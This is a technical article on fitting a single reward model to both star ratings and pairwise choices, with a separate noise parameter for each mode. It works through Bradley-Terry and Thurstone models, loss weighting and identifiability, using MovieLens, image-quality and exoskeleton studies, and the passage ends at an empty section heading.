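# Learning rewards from choices and ratings with a separate noise parameter for each

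## Choices, ratings and the reward behind them

Reward learning means inferring from what people say and do how much they value things. A model assigns each item a number, called its reward, that represents how much a person values it. Economists call roughly the same quantity utility, and psychologists call it a latent score because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers use learned rewards to train robots and language models, whose goals are hard to write out by hand.

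Members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, rate films they have seen from half a star to five stars. A member might give a thriller four stars and a comedy three and a half, then pick the comedy a week later when a friend asks which of the two she would rather watch again. Her ratings and her choice seem to answer the same question about her taste, but they conflict.

A feedback mode is the form in which a person answers. The member's stars are ratings, which are numbers or categories that a person gives to one item on its own. Her reply to the friend is a comparison, a choice of the better of two items. Other modes include naming a price for something and demonstrating a task to a robot.

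Perhaps she was careless one of the two times. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, looked at 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings were mostly close, with a correlation of 0.86, but they were identical only 49% of the time. The scale moves in half-star steps, so about half of the repeat ratings differed from the first by at least the half star that separates the thriller from the comedy.

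A modeller who expects this much inconsistency can still fit one reward per film to both the star ratings and the choices if the model allows for error. A pooled model allows for it with a separate noise parameter for each feedback mode, so the less reliable mode has less influence on the estimated reward.

### From a reward to an answer

The standard model of comparisons bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It turns the rewards of two items, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a person chooses A:

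P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[r(A) − r(B)]))

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either item, and as β grows towards infinity, the probability of choosing the item with the higher reward approaches 1. Some authors use the inverse, 1/β, called the temperature. Suppose the thriller has a reward of 4, the comedy 3.5, and β is 2. Then β times the difference is 1, and the member picks the thriller with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. She picks the comedy, which she values less, about 27% of the time. If β were 10, she would pick it less than 1% of the time.

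For ratings, the simplest model adds normally distributed noise to the reward:

rating of A = r(A) + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The rating noise, σ, is the standard deviation of ratings around the value that the reward implies. In this example, σ is one star, and the member's ratings average 4 for the thriller and 3.5 for the comedy. The difference between one rating of each film has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so she rates the comedy higher with probability 0.36. She therefore puts the films in the wrong order more often when she rates them than when she chooses between them.

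Both formulas are simplifications. Real star scales stop at five, but normal noise has no upper limit. The expected rating also need not equal the reward. The link function, which turns a reward into an expected answer, may be a stretched or shifted line, or a curve, for ratings. The size of β is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability the same.

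People also differ in how generously they give stars. Chen and colleagues write a rating as the sum of the film's common appeal, the member's generosity, the personal match between member and film, and "the noise of the occasion", which covers the mood, the company and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same model for judgments of image quality, with a true score, a bias for each observer and an error term. Comparisons have the advantage that this bias cancels, because a generous person is generous to both items.

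The repeat ratings on MovieLens allow a rough guess at σ. If only the occasion changed between the two ratings, their correlation would equal the share of the variance that is not noise. A correlation of 0.86 leaves 14% for noise, which puts σ at a little over a third of the overall spread of ratings. This is a strong assumption, because some people's tastes change over three years, and counting those changes as noise makes the estimate too high. Any member who remembered the old rating and repeated it would lower the estimate.

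### Why ask in both ways

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward leaves them unchanged. A member's comparisons can therefore rank her films without showing whether she likes any of them. Ratings place each film on an absolute scale, but that scale can shift between experiments. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that an image rated 4 out of 5 in one experiment might get a 2 in another, where the observers had different training or saw a different range of distortions.

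The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of items. A set of N items contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so 60 films need 60 ratings but 1,770 comparisons to cover every pair. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) tested star ratings against exhaustive comparison. Participants clearly preferred the ranking from their own comparisons, but it took longer to produce.

A single rating tends to take longer than a single comparison, but rating every item is quicker than comparing every pair. In an experiment on image quality, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured 7.7 seconds for a rating and 3.4 seconds for a comparison. At those speeds, a person would need about eight minutes to rate 60 images and 100 minutes to compare every pair. In practice nobody needs to compare every pair, since many have an obvious answer. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, participants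 finished a page of comparisons about six seconds sooner than a page of ratings, and the two methods led to very similar results.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe ratings as better for items that people can easily tell apart, and comparisons as better for items that differ only slightly. In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), participants first rated how pleasant various ultrasound stimuli felt, then compared only those pairs whose ratings were less than two points apart.

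Pooling ratings with comparisons can also help when the comparisons are incomplete. If nobody has compared any musical with any western, the comparisons may rank the musicals and rank the westerns, but they cannot place both on one scale. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had this problem with data in which people judged ages from photographs. The comparisons fell into separate groups, and the researchers could produce a common scale only after adding the ratings.

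In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) give further reasons for combining types of feedback. One type may help correct biases in another, and some types suit a given task or person better. They also warn that each type may introduce its own biases.

### Many kinds of feedback as noisy choices

The Bradley-Terry model covers a choice between two items. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed that much other behaviour has the same structure. In this account, a person giving feedback chooses from a set of options, which is often implicit, and noisily favours those that score higher on a single reward. A modeller has to specify the set of options and a "grounding", which links each option to something that has a reward. The paper is about robots, so the rewards belong to trajectories, the courses of action that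 a robot might follow.

In a comparison the options are the two trajectories on show, and the grounding is trivial. In a demonstration the options are all the trajectories that the person could have demonstrated. The off switch is a less obvious case. A person watching a robot can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot's trajectory so far, followed by standing still. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory that the robot was going to complete. Someone who presses the switch has therefore given evidence that stopping has the higher reward. For any set of options, the probability of choosing option c is

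P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / [sum of exp(β·r(c′)) over all options c′]

where r(c) is the reward of whatever c stands for. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form above by assuming that a person settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. Many probability distributions have the same average shortfall, and the exponential is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The member who picks the wrong film 27% of the time, losing half a point each time, has an average shortfall of about 0.13.

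Their catalogue of feedback types does not include star ratings. The nearest entry is reward and punishment, where a person gives the robot +1 or −1. They interpret even this as a comparison, because experiments had shown that people praise or punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. A numerical rating can still be modelled as a noisy choice. If a person picks the number y with a probability proportional to exp(−β·(y − r)²), and y can take any value, then y follows a normal distribution around r with σ² = 1/(2β). A high β therefore corresponds to a low σ, and both mean that the answer is reliable. However, the person is now trying to report a number accurately rather than to get the better item.

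When every answer has a probability under the same reward, a modeller can combine different kinds of answers by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues give a formula for this in which each answer has its own β, but in their own trials of combined feedback they treated answers as free of error. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observed that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for all kinds of feedback. They doubted that one value could be right. Steering a robot through a task may be much harder than saying which of two attempts looked better, and people presumably make more mistakes at the harder job.

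### Random error and mode effects

So far the member's conflicting answers about the thriller and the comedy have counted as an accident. Some conflicts between modes are too regular for that. The classic example comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets, among them this one:

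- the safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

On average the bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Many who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Choosing one item over another while rating or pricing the other higher is called a preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

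Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point. Economists have since argued over how much of the pattern is error. The experiment shows that two kinds of feedback, here choices and prices, can disagree in a consistent direction. It is not evidence that choices and star ratings disagree in the same way, because Lichtenstein and Slovic held that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on the probabilities.

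In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student shows both sorts of inconsistency. He was offered a safe bet, with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and a long shot, with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. The variation in the long shot's price looks like random error, which would average out with more repetitions, perhaps near 567, the mean of these three answers. But nothing suggests that the average would fall to 400, his price for the safe bet. When the interviewer pressed him, the student explained that he could not have bid more than 400 for the safe bet, since it paid no more than that, and that he would still take it every time.

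His steady gap is a mode effect, a systematic difference between the answers given about the same items in two feedback modes, which remains when answers are averaged. The mean of n ratings with independent noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so 100 ratings with a σ of one star estimate an item's reward r to within about a tenth of a star. If a mode also shifts answers about the item by some amount m, those 100 ratings estimate r + m instead. An m that is equal for all items does little damage because it leaves their order unchanged, as when a generous rater adds half a star to everything. An m that is large for long shots and small for safe bets can reverse the order, and collecting more data will not correct it.

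In a pooled model, random error and mode effects both appear as answers that the shared reward fails to predict. The model accounts for such answers with its noise parameters, β and σ, and a lower β or a higher σ makes almost any conflict more probable under the model. A fitted value of either could therefore reflect an erratic person, or a consistent person whose choices and ratings follow different rules.

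## How one reward is fitted to both kinds of answer

The MovieLens member gave the thriller four stars and the comedy three and a half, but chose the comedy over the thriller. Fitting a pooled model means finding the two rewards that make all three answers jointly most probable, and those rewards depend heavily on β and σ.

### The joint likelihood

The likelihood of a set of rewards is the probability of the observed answers if those rewards were correct. If each answer depends only on the rewards and on its own random error, the probabilities multiply:

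L(r, β, σ) = [product of P(chosen over rejected) over all comparisons] × [product of p(rating) over all ratings]

The rewards appear in both brackets, β only in the first and σ only in the second. With Bradley-Terry comparisons and normally distributed rating noise, the logarithm is, apart from a constant,

log L = −Σ log(1 + exp(−β·[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])) − Σ [(y − r)²/(2σ²) + log σ]

The first sum is over the comparisons and the second is over the ratings. Here y is a rating and r is the reward of the rated item. An optimiser then searches for the rewards and noise parameters that maximise log L.

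For the member, let d be the thriller's reward minus the comedy's. Her stars alone put d at 0.5. Her choice alone gives no finite estimate, because the probability of choosing the comedy keeps rising as d falls towards minus infinity. Her stars and choice together do give a finite estimate. With β = 1 and σ = 1, the likelihood peaks at d = −0.33, which puts the comedy a third of a star ahead. Setting σ = 0.5 treats her stars as more reliable, and the same answers then give a peak at d = 0.22, which puts the thriller ahead.

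Multiplying the two brackets requires two assumptions, which Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) state in *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*. Ratings and comparisons must measure the same underlying quantity, and they must be independent given that quantity. A mode effect violates the first assumption. The second fails if the member remembers her stars when she chooses, because her choice then repeats the error in her ratings. A modeller who doubts that the modes share a reward can train a separate reward model for each, but loses the benefits of pooling.

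### Why ratings need their own link function

A choice between two films has no units, but a rating comes in stars, or in points out of 100. A pooled model therefore needs a link function for ratings, and the simplest is a straight line:

expected rating = slope × reward + offset

The unit of reward is arbitrary, so the modeller has to choose one. The formula for log L above fixes the slope at 1, so reward is measured in stars and β is fitted to the choices. Other modellers fix the noise in comparisons and estimate the slope. The offset can be estimated only from the ratings.

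With a straight line, each extra half star stands for the same extra reward. But if the member saves five stars for a handful of favourites, the step from four and a half to five covers much more reward than the step from three to three and a half. A model with category cutoffs allows for this by dividing the reward scale into unequal intervals, one for each possible rating. The member gives the rating whose interval contains their noisy impression.

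Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a link of this kind for scores that language models give to other models' answers. The odds that a judge gives score k instead of k − 1 are

exp(reward − difficulty of the prompt − severity of the judge − τₖ)

where τₖ is the threshold for that step, and the thresholds need not be evenly spaced. The formula contains no separate noise parameter, so its logistic curve fixes how much the scores scatter for a given reward.

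Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, also do not estimate rating noise. They treat a rating from 0 to M as the number of successes in M trials, each with success probability p, where p is the item's quality (0 is best). The same p determines the comparisons, through a Bradley-Terry formula with one free parameter that corresponds to β. It also determines the spread of ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, an item in the middle has a standard deviation of exactly one point, and an item near either end has almost none. Because p must lie between 0 and 1, the ratings also fix the scale, and Pearce and Erosheva prove that unlimited data would determine all the parameters. However, if real ratings vary more than the model allows, only the noise parameter for comparisons can adjust.

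### A linear link with its own noise

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fix the comparison noise and estimate the rest. They start from a model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927, in which a person who looks at image i forms an impression. Impressions follow a normal distribution around the image's true quality qᵢ, with the same standard deviation s for every image (the paper writes σ for s). The person picks the image that makes the better impression, so

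P(i over j) = Φ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / (√2·s))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Setting s to 1.0484 gives the scale a simple meaning: when two images are one unit apart, 75% of people choose the better one. The curve is nearly the same as Bradley-Terry's. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, uses an adaptation of the method in which impressions follow a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, and this yields Bradley-Terry exactly.

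For a rating m, the model is

a·m + b = qᵢ + noise, where the noise has standard deviation a·c·s

The parameters a and b convert rating points into units of quality, and c lets the rating noise differ from the comparison noise. The researchers estimate a, b and c together with the qualities. They add a weak prior that pulls the qualities towards their mean, which keeps them finite when every observer prefers the same image.

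As the equation stands, ratings have a standard deviation of c·s rating points, so c depends on the rating scale. Suppose people rate images out of 100, ten points correspond to one unit of quality, and ratings scatter by 15 points. Then a is 0.1 and c is 15/1.0484, or about 14.3. If the same people were equally consistent on a ten-point scale, a would be 1 and c about 1.43. The product a·c is 1.43 in both cases, and this product is the ratio of the noise in ratings to the noise in choices. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues interpret c itself as that ratio, so that 1.5 means 50% more noise in ratings. Their published values should probably be read this way, because under the equation as written, their estimate of 1.24 for a set of images rated out of 100 would mean that ratings scattered by only 1.3 points, which is hardly credible for human observers.

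The printed formula gives the probability density of the converted rating, a·m + b. The density of the rating itself has an extra factor of a, which an implementation needs to include. Without it, an optimiser can raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking a towards zero and moving all the qualities closer together, because the converted ratings then agree almost perfectly.

Average ratings and the qualities inferred from comparisons fitted a straight line well. Across 60 compressed videos, their correlation was 0.98. In a larger set of images, the line fitted poorly only for a few of the most damaged ones, whose inferred qualities were lower than their ratings implied.

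Mikhailiuk and colleagues extended the model to four image datasets, with a separate a, b and c for each. They collected 6,000 new comparisons to link the datasets, then fitted 571,215 comparisons and 27,676 ratings at once to put 4,159 images on one scale. When they held back some of the comparisons between datasets, the scale correctly ordered 97% of the pairs that were at least one unit apart. They had tried to include other datasets but left them out because the scores were too inconsistent with the new comparisons, so the 97% result covers only datasets already found to be consistent enough to include.

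Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues simulated observers judging 30 images to test what is gained by mixing ratings and comparisons. They set the rating noise at 0.5, 1, 1.24 and 2 times the comparison noise, and assumed each answer took as long as it had taken real people. For a given total time, the less noisy mode gave the smallest errors, and a half-and-half mixture did reasonably well throughout. When ratings were twice as noisy as comparisons, the mixture's errors were close to those from comparisons alone. Mixing therefore limits the risk of relying on the noisier mode when it isn't known which one that is.

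The mixture was more useful when the simulated comparisons fell into two unconnected groups, as the real judgments of age did. With ten observers and a fifth of the ratings missing, the pooled model had a typical error of 0.207 units, nearly as low as the 0.200 from a fully connected set of comparisons. Ratings alone took about the same total time and had an error of 0.277.

### Ratings as comparisons with a threshold

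In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) remove much of the difference between choices and ratings. Their model, SCoRa ("Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings"), treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose reward is r₀. A positive rating means that the item wins this comparison, and a negative one means that it loses. The researchers estimate r₀ along with the rewards.

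Comparisons in SCoRa may be graded, so that a person can say that A is slightly or much better than B. The probability of a comparison x between A and B, and of a rating y of A, are

P(x) ∝ f(x)·exp(x·[r(A) − r(B)])

P(y) ∝ g(y)·exp(y·[r(A) − r₀])

where ∝ means "proportional to". The functions f and g are what the researchers call root laws. When the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers simply follow the root law, so f describes the answers people give when two items are equally good. A higher reward for A then tilts this distribution towards larger answers.

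These formulas have no β or σ because the root laws f and g determine the noise. If f puts half its probability on −1 and half on +1, the first formula becomes Bradley-Terry with β = 2. Coding the same answers as −½ and +½ gives β = 1, so the noise level depends on how the modeller codes the answers. For ratings, if g is a normal distribution with variance v, then ratings are normal with mean v·[r(A) − r₀] and variance v, so v is both the slope of the link and the variance around it. Dividing the standard deviation √v by the slope v gives a rating noise of 1/√v in units of reward, so a wider root law makes ratings more informative. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimate the slope and the noise separately. Fageot and colleagues describe SCoRa as roughly a generalisation of that earlier model, but in their experiments they choose the root laws in advance.

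In return for this structure they can prove several things about the fitted rewards, which they find by maximising the likelihood times a normal prior:

- There is exactly one best fit, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a worse one.
- Changing a comparison in A's favour never lowers A's estimated reward relative to B's, and raising a rating of A never lowers A relative to the threshold.
- Adding, removing or changing one answer can move the estimates only by a limited amount, as long as the answers themselves have a maximum size.

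The last guarantee does not hold for a normal root law, which allows unbounded ratings. All three guarantees describe how the estimates respond to data, so they would hold even if people's ratings and choices reflected two different rewards.

Fageot and colleagues tested the model on simulated answers about 100 items. At first they counted a rating and a comparison equally against the budget and chose items at random. Mixing the two brought no benefit. The correlation between true and estimated rewards rose towards 1 at almost the same rate whether the budget went to ratings, to comparisons or half to each, with comparisons very slightly ahead. Fitting the model with the wrong root laws (normal when the true ones were uniform) made little difference.

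They then looked for conditions under which mixing would win, and found some:

- True rewards have a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few items are far better than the rest.
- The measure of accuracy gives each item a weight that grows exponentially with its true reward, and so depends mostly on the top items.
- Ratings come first, and the comparisons that follow concentrate on items with high ratings.
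- A comparison costs three or eight times as much as a rating.

In the most favourable case, the items also belonged to five known groups, so the model could learn about an item from others in its group. With a budget of 100,000 units and comparisons at eight units each, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for ratings or comparisons alone and over 0.9 for a mixture of the two. It stayed near 0.9 whether comparisons took 10% or 90% of the budget. Fageot and colleagues' explanation is that ratings, which use less of the budget, quickly show which items are good. But ratings compare every item with the same threshold, so they give little information about the order of items far above it. Comparisons between the best items supply that order.

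The size of the gain depends on an unrealistic amount of data. Using half of that budget for ratings gives 50,000 of them, or 500 per item, and even a 10% share gives 100 per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that no single user would give several independent ratings of the same thing. The simulated ratings and comparisons also come from the same reward, and a study would have to establish that this is true of real people.

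### Thumbs-up ratings and the choice of the next question

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, work with much smaller budgets. Their problem is to find the best k items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, when each human judgment costs something. Evaluators either give one item a thumbs up or down or say which of two items is better. The two formulas share the rewards but have separate rationality coefficients:

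P(i over j) = Φ(β₁·[r(i) − r(j)])

P(thumbs up for i) = Φ(β₀·[r(i) − r₀])

Each β equals 1/√(1 + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the extra noise in that mode.

Such answers cannot determine the unit of reward, so Goldberger and Rudi fix it by choosing how widely rewards vary across items. They then calculate β₁, β₀ and r₀ from quantities a manager might be able to estimate: how often a comparison of two random items is correct, how often a rating is correct, and what share of items gets a thumbs up. In most of their simulations, comparisons are right 85% of the time and ratings 75%, with half the items getting a thumbs up. This gives β₁ = 0.439 and β₀ = 0.316. Only part of the difference in accuracy comes from noise. Comparisons are also easier because two random items tend to differ more in reward than a random item and the threshold do. If β₁ were also 0.316, comparisons would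 still be right 80% of the time.

The noise in ratings has to cover both the difficulty of judging the item and uncertainty about the threshold for a thumbs up, which varies from person to person. Goldberger and Rudi do not estimate each evaluator's severity or accuracy. They use one set of parameters for everyone and let the noise terms account for the differences. This is convenient, but it treats each deviation as independent. A strict evaluator who rates twenty applicants is strict with all of them, so her errors do not cancel out.

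Their own test of this simplification was mild because every answer came from a different simulated evaluator, so no evaluator's severity could affect more than one answer. They gave the evaluators two different thresholds and found that the quality of the final selection barely changed. Wrong noise values hurt the selection more. When the simulated evaluators were right 85% of the time in ratings and 90% in comparisons, but the model was still set to 75% and 85%, the selected items' shortfall in total reward, relative to the true best k, was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than with the correct values.

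After every answer, Goldberger and Rudi's method calculates which question to ask next. It keeps an estimate of each reward, with its uncertainty, and sets a cutoff such that k items are expected to lie above it. A selected item may really belong below the cutoff, or a rejected one above it. The method adds up the expected size of these mistakes over all items and asks the question that should reduce the total most per unit of budget used. An early version overvalued ratings because they reveal the average reward of the whole pool. This reduces uncertainty about every item but doesn't help identify the best ones. Goldberger and Rudi corrected this by letting the cutoff move up and down with the rewards. Near the end of the budget, the method usually switches to a simpler rule, which picks the question with the greatest expected effect on the selection.

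In simulations with 10 to 160 items and a budget of four units per item, the method collected mostly ratings at first and mostly comparisons later, without being instructed to. With 80 items, the more accurate evaluators and the right noise values, it used almost none of the first half of the budget on comparisons, but over 90% of the last three eighths. With the wrong noise values, its uncertainty about items with several thumbs up fell too soon, and it started comparing those items before it had rated enough of the others.

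Ratings alone did badly, with a shortfall between 1.34 and 15.9 times that of the full method. Comparisons alone did about as well as the full method when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When a comparison cost three times as much, the shortfall grew by between 57% and 167% for comparisons alone, but by between 43% and 88% for the full method, which could also use ratings. As in the simulations by Fageot and colleagues, combining comparisons and ratings mattered most when comparisons were expensive and only the top items counted.

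### How noise sets the weight of an answer

Fisher information measures how much an answer contributes to an estimate. It is the average curvature of the log-likelihood around the true value. Information from independent answers adds up, and with plenty of data the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total.

A Bradley-Terry comparison of two items gives information β²·p·(1 − p) about the difference between their rewards, where p is the probability of choosing the first item. Near a tie, p is about ½, so with β = 1 the information is about 0.25. Rating each item once gives an estimate of the same difference with variance 2σ², and therefore information 1/(2σ²). When σ is 1, this is 0.5, so a pair of ratings is as informative as two comparisons. When σ is 1.5, it is 0.22, slightly less than one comparison. A pair of ratings and one comparison are equally informative when σ is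 √2, about 1.41.

The balance also depends on how far apart the items are. When d is 3, the better item wins 95% of the time, and the information in a comparison falls to 0.045 because the answer is easy to predict. The information in a pair of ratings stays the same at any distance until the ratings reach the end of the scale. This is the statistical reason for using ratings to sort a wide range of items and comparisons to separate close ones.

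The values that Goldberger and Rudi use show why their method saves comparisons for later. In their model, a comparison near a tie carries information of about 0.123 on the difference between two items. A pair of thumbs-up ratings carries 0.032 if both items are close to the threshold, and less if they are far above it, as the best items usually are. The comparison is nearly four times as informative and costs two or three units, while the pair of ratings costs two. Early on, however, the close items have not yet been identified, and a rating helps place an item relative to all the others at once.

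### Loss weights as noise parameters

People who train neural networks usually describe fitting as minimising a loss. For comparisons the standard loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the observed choices, and for ratings it is often squared error. A common way to learn from both is to add them with a weight λ:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])) + λ·Σ (y − r)²

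This is the negative of log L from the start of the section, with β = 1 and λ = 1/(2σ²), except that it omits the log σ term, which is constant when σ is fixed. Choosing λ is therefore the same as choosing σ, which equals 1/√(2λ). A weight of 0.5 sets the rating noise to 1 star, and a weight of 0.22 sets it to about 1.5 stars. Adding the two losses without weighting them (λ = 1) implicitly assumes a rating noise of about 0.71 stars.

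Many programs make the assumption even harder to see by dividing each loss by its number of answers before adding the two. With 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 ratings, this multiplies the weight of each rating by ten relative to each comparison, so λ = 1 corresponds to a σ of only 0.22 stars. The loss also measures reward in stars while fixing β at 1, which assumes that people choose a film one star better than the alternative 73% of the time. Avoiding this assumption requires estimating β or the slope of the rating link.

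Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, made the same connection in computer vision, for a network that estimates distances in a photograph and labels the objects. They let the network learn σ by restoring the log σ term, which makes the best σ equal to the typical size of the remaining errors. Without that term, increasing σ would always lower the loss, and the squared error would end up having no effect on training. In one experiment, the learned weights gave a depth error of 0.533 pixels, compared with 0.573 for the best fixed weights they tried.

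Weighting the cross-entropy has the same effect as having more or fewer comparisons, whereas changing β changes what each comparison implies about the rewards. Suppose 73% of people choose A over B. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward difference is 1, and multiplying the loss by any positive weight leaves it at 1, because the weight only changes how much the comparisons count relative to the ratings. With β = 2, the best-fitting difference is 0.5. Kendall and colleagues treat the weight and β as interchangeable, which they call a simplifying assumption. It is exact only when the weight is 1.

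Katoch and colleagues include such a weight in their likelihood. They raise the comparison part to the power ω and the rating part to the power 1 − ω, and warn that ω must be chosen carefully. In their experiments they set ω to 0.5, which leaves the balance between the two parts unchanged. The relative influence of ratings and comparisons then depends on the number of answers of each kind and the shape of the two formulas.

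The same decision arises in research on exoskeletons, powered frames that help people walk. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) turns ratings into additional comparisons. Direct comparisons get a weight of 1, and both kinds have the same noise parameters, so only the weights can account for a difference in reliability. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead gives each kind its own noise parameter and assumes that ratings are noisier, because a consistent rating requires the wearer to remember every earlier way of walking, whereas a comparison involves only the last two. The settings ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 for ratings and from 0.02 to 0.06 for comparisons, a ratio of about five, based on a reasonable guess about human memory. *ROIAL* (2020), which fitted one reward to the ratings and comparisons of three exoskeleton users,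 lists the high noise in the ratings as a limitation and proposes a separate study to measure it.

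## Estimating the noise parameters

A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Comparisons alone do not identify β, because the probability of a choice depends only on the product β·[r(A) − r(B)]. If the MovieLens member picks the thriller over the comedy 73% of the time, that product is 1. The reward difference could be 0.5 with β = 2, or 0.1 with β = 10. More choices would only make the estimate of the product more precise.

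Thumbs-up ratings don't determine the units of reward either, so Goldberger and Rudi have to fix them by assumption. However, the ratio of their two rationality coefficients doesn't depend on the units, so the data can show whether choices or ratings are noisier and by how much. Star ratings, unlike thumbs-up ratings, supply a unit of reward.

### What a second mode adds

Suppose the member also rates both films many times, and her average ratings differ by half a star. If her ratings and choices follow the same reward, and her average rating of each film equals its reward, then β = 1/0.5 = 2. The spread of her ratings around each film's average gives σ.

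The two noise levels are easiest to compare in Thurstone's model, where her impression of each film varies with standard deviation s. If she chooses the better film 73% of the time when two films are half a star apart, s is about 0.57 stars. If her ratings have a standard deviation σ of one star, they are about 1.7 times as noisy as the impressions behind her choices. Measuring in half stars would double both numbers but leave the ratio unchanged.

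With only two films, this calculation produces a β whether or not its assumptions hold, but a third film can test them. If a western averages 3 stars and the thriller 4, then with β = 2 she should pick the thriller over the western 88% of the time. If she picks it only 73% of the time, no single β fits both pairs. Either the link function is not a straight line or her choices and ratings follow different rewards, and further tests are needed to tell which. An optimiser would still return a compromise β, with no warning of the mismatch.

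A wrong link function also makes the estimate of β depend on which films are sampled. If a half star near the top of the member's scale covers twice as much reward as one in the middle, β per star will look twice as high among her favourites as among average films. Researchers who ask mostly about her favourites will then conclude that she chooses very reliably.

### Different items, single answers and different people

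Now suppose the member rates only comedies and compares only thrillers. Her ratings show how widely the comedies vary in stars, and her comparisons show how widely the thrillers vary in units of 1/β. The data don't show how to convert between these units. A modeller can assume that both genres vary equally in reward, but if the thrillers vary twice as widely, the estimate of β will be twice its true value.

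Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues faced this problem when they added LIVE, a set of 779 distorted images with ratings but no comparisons, to a larger set, TID2013. To relate the LIVE ratings to the comparison scale, they reused comparisons from an earlier study and collected 1,158 more between LIVE images of similar quality. Another 946 comparisons between LIVE and TID2013 images put both sets on one scale.

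Too few answers per item cause a different problem. If every film has one rating and its own free reward parameter, the model can set each reward equal to the rating and shrink σ towards zero, which raises the likelihood without limit. Comparisons cannot prevent this, because their part of the likelihood stays finite. With n ratings per film and no other data, the best-fitting reward is their mean, and the estimate of σ² averages (n − 1)/n of its true value, or half when there are two ratings, however many films there are. Comparisons of the same films reduce this bias, as does predicting rewards from features that many films share.

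Researchers often ask many people once each instead of questioning the same people repeatedly. The resulting noise parameter combines disagreement between people with variation in each person's answers from day to day, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say of theirs. If 73 people in 100 would always choose the thriller and 27 would always choose the comedy, the data look the same as if each of the 100 had a 73% chance of choosing the thriller. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by asking the same people again, as in the repeat ratings on MovieLens.

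Disagreement between people can also make one mode look noisier than the other. *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) separates differences in how people perceive an item from differences in how they turn that perception into an answer. For example, people judging whether an online comment is toxic differ in how much weight they give to profanity and in how toxic a comment must seem before they apply the label. Differences in perception affect both choices and ratings, but how generously or strictly people use the scale affects only ratings.

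Suppose generosity varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, and all other noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 stars in both ratings and comparisons. A model with no term for generosity will estimate the rating noise as √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 star, or 1.25 times the comparison noise, even though nobody is less consistent when rating. The equation that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues fit to pooled data has no such term, so their estimates of rating noise include differences in generosity.

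A similar problem arises with comparisons when some raters pay no attention. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a quality q. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks at random. A rater with q = 0.8 gets even the most obvious pairs wrong 10% of the time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can fit such errors only by lowering β for everyone, so it underestimates how well attentive raters distinguish close items. Estimating q separately requires many answers from each rater, including some about obvious pairs.

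### Fitted values for images and video

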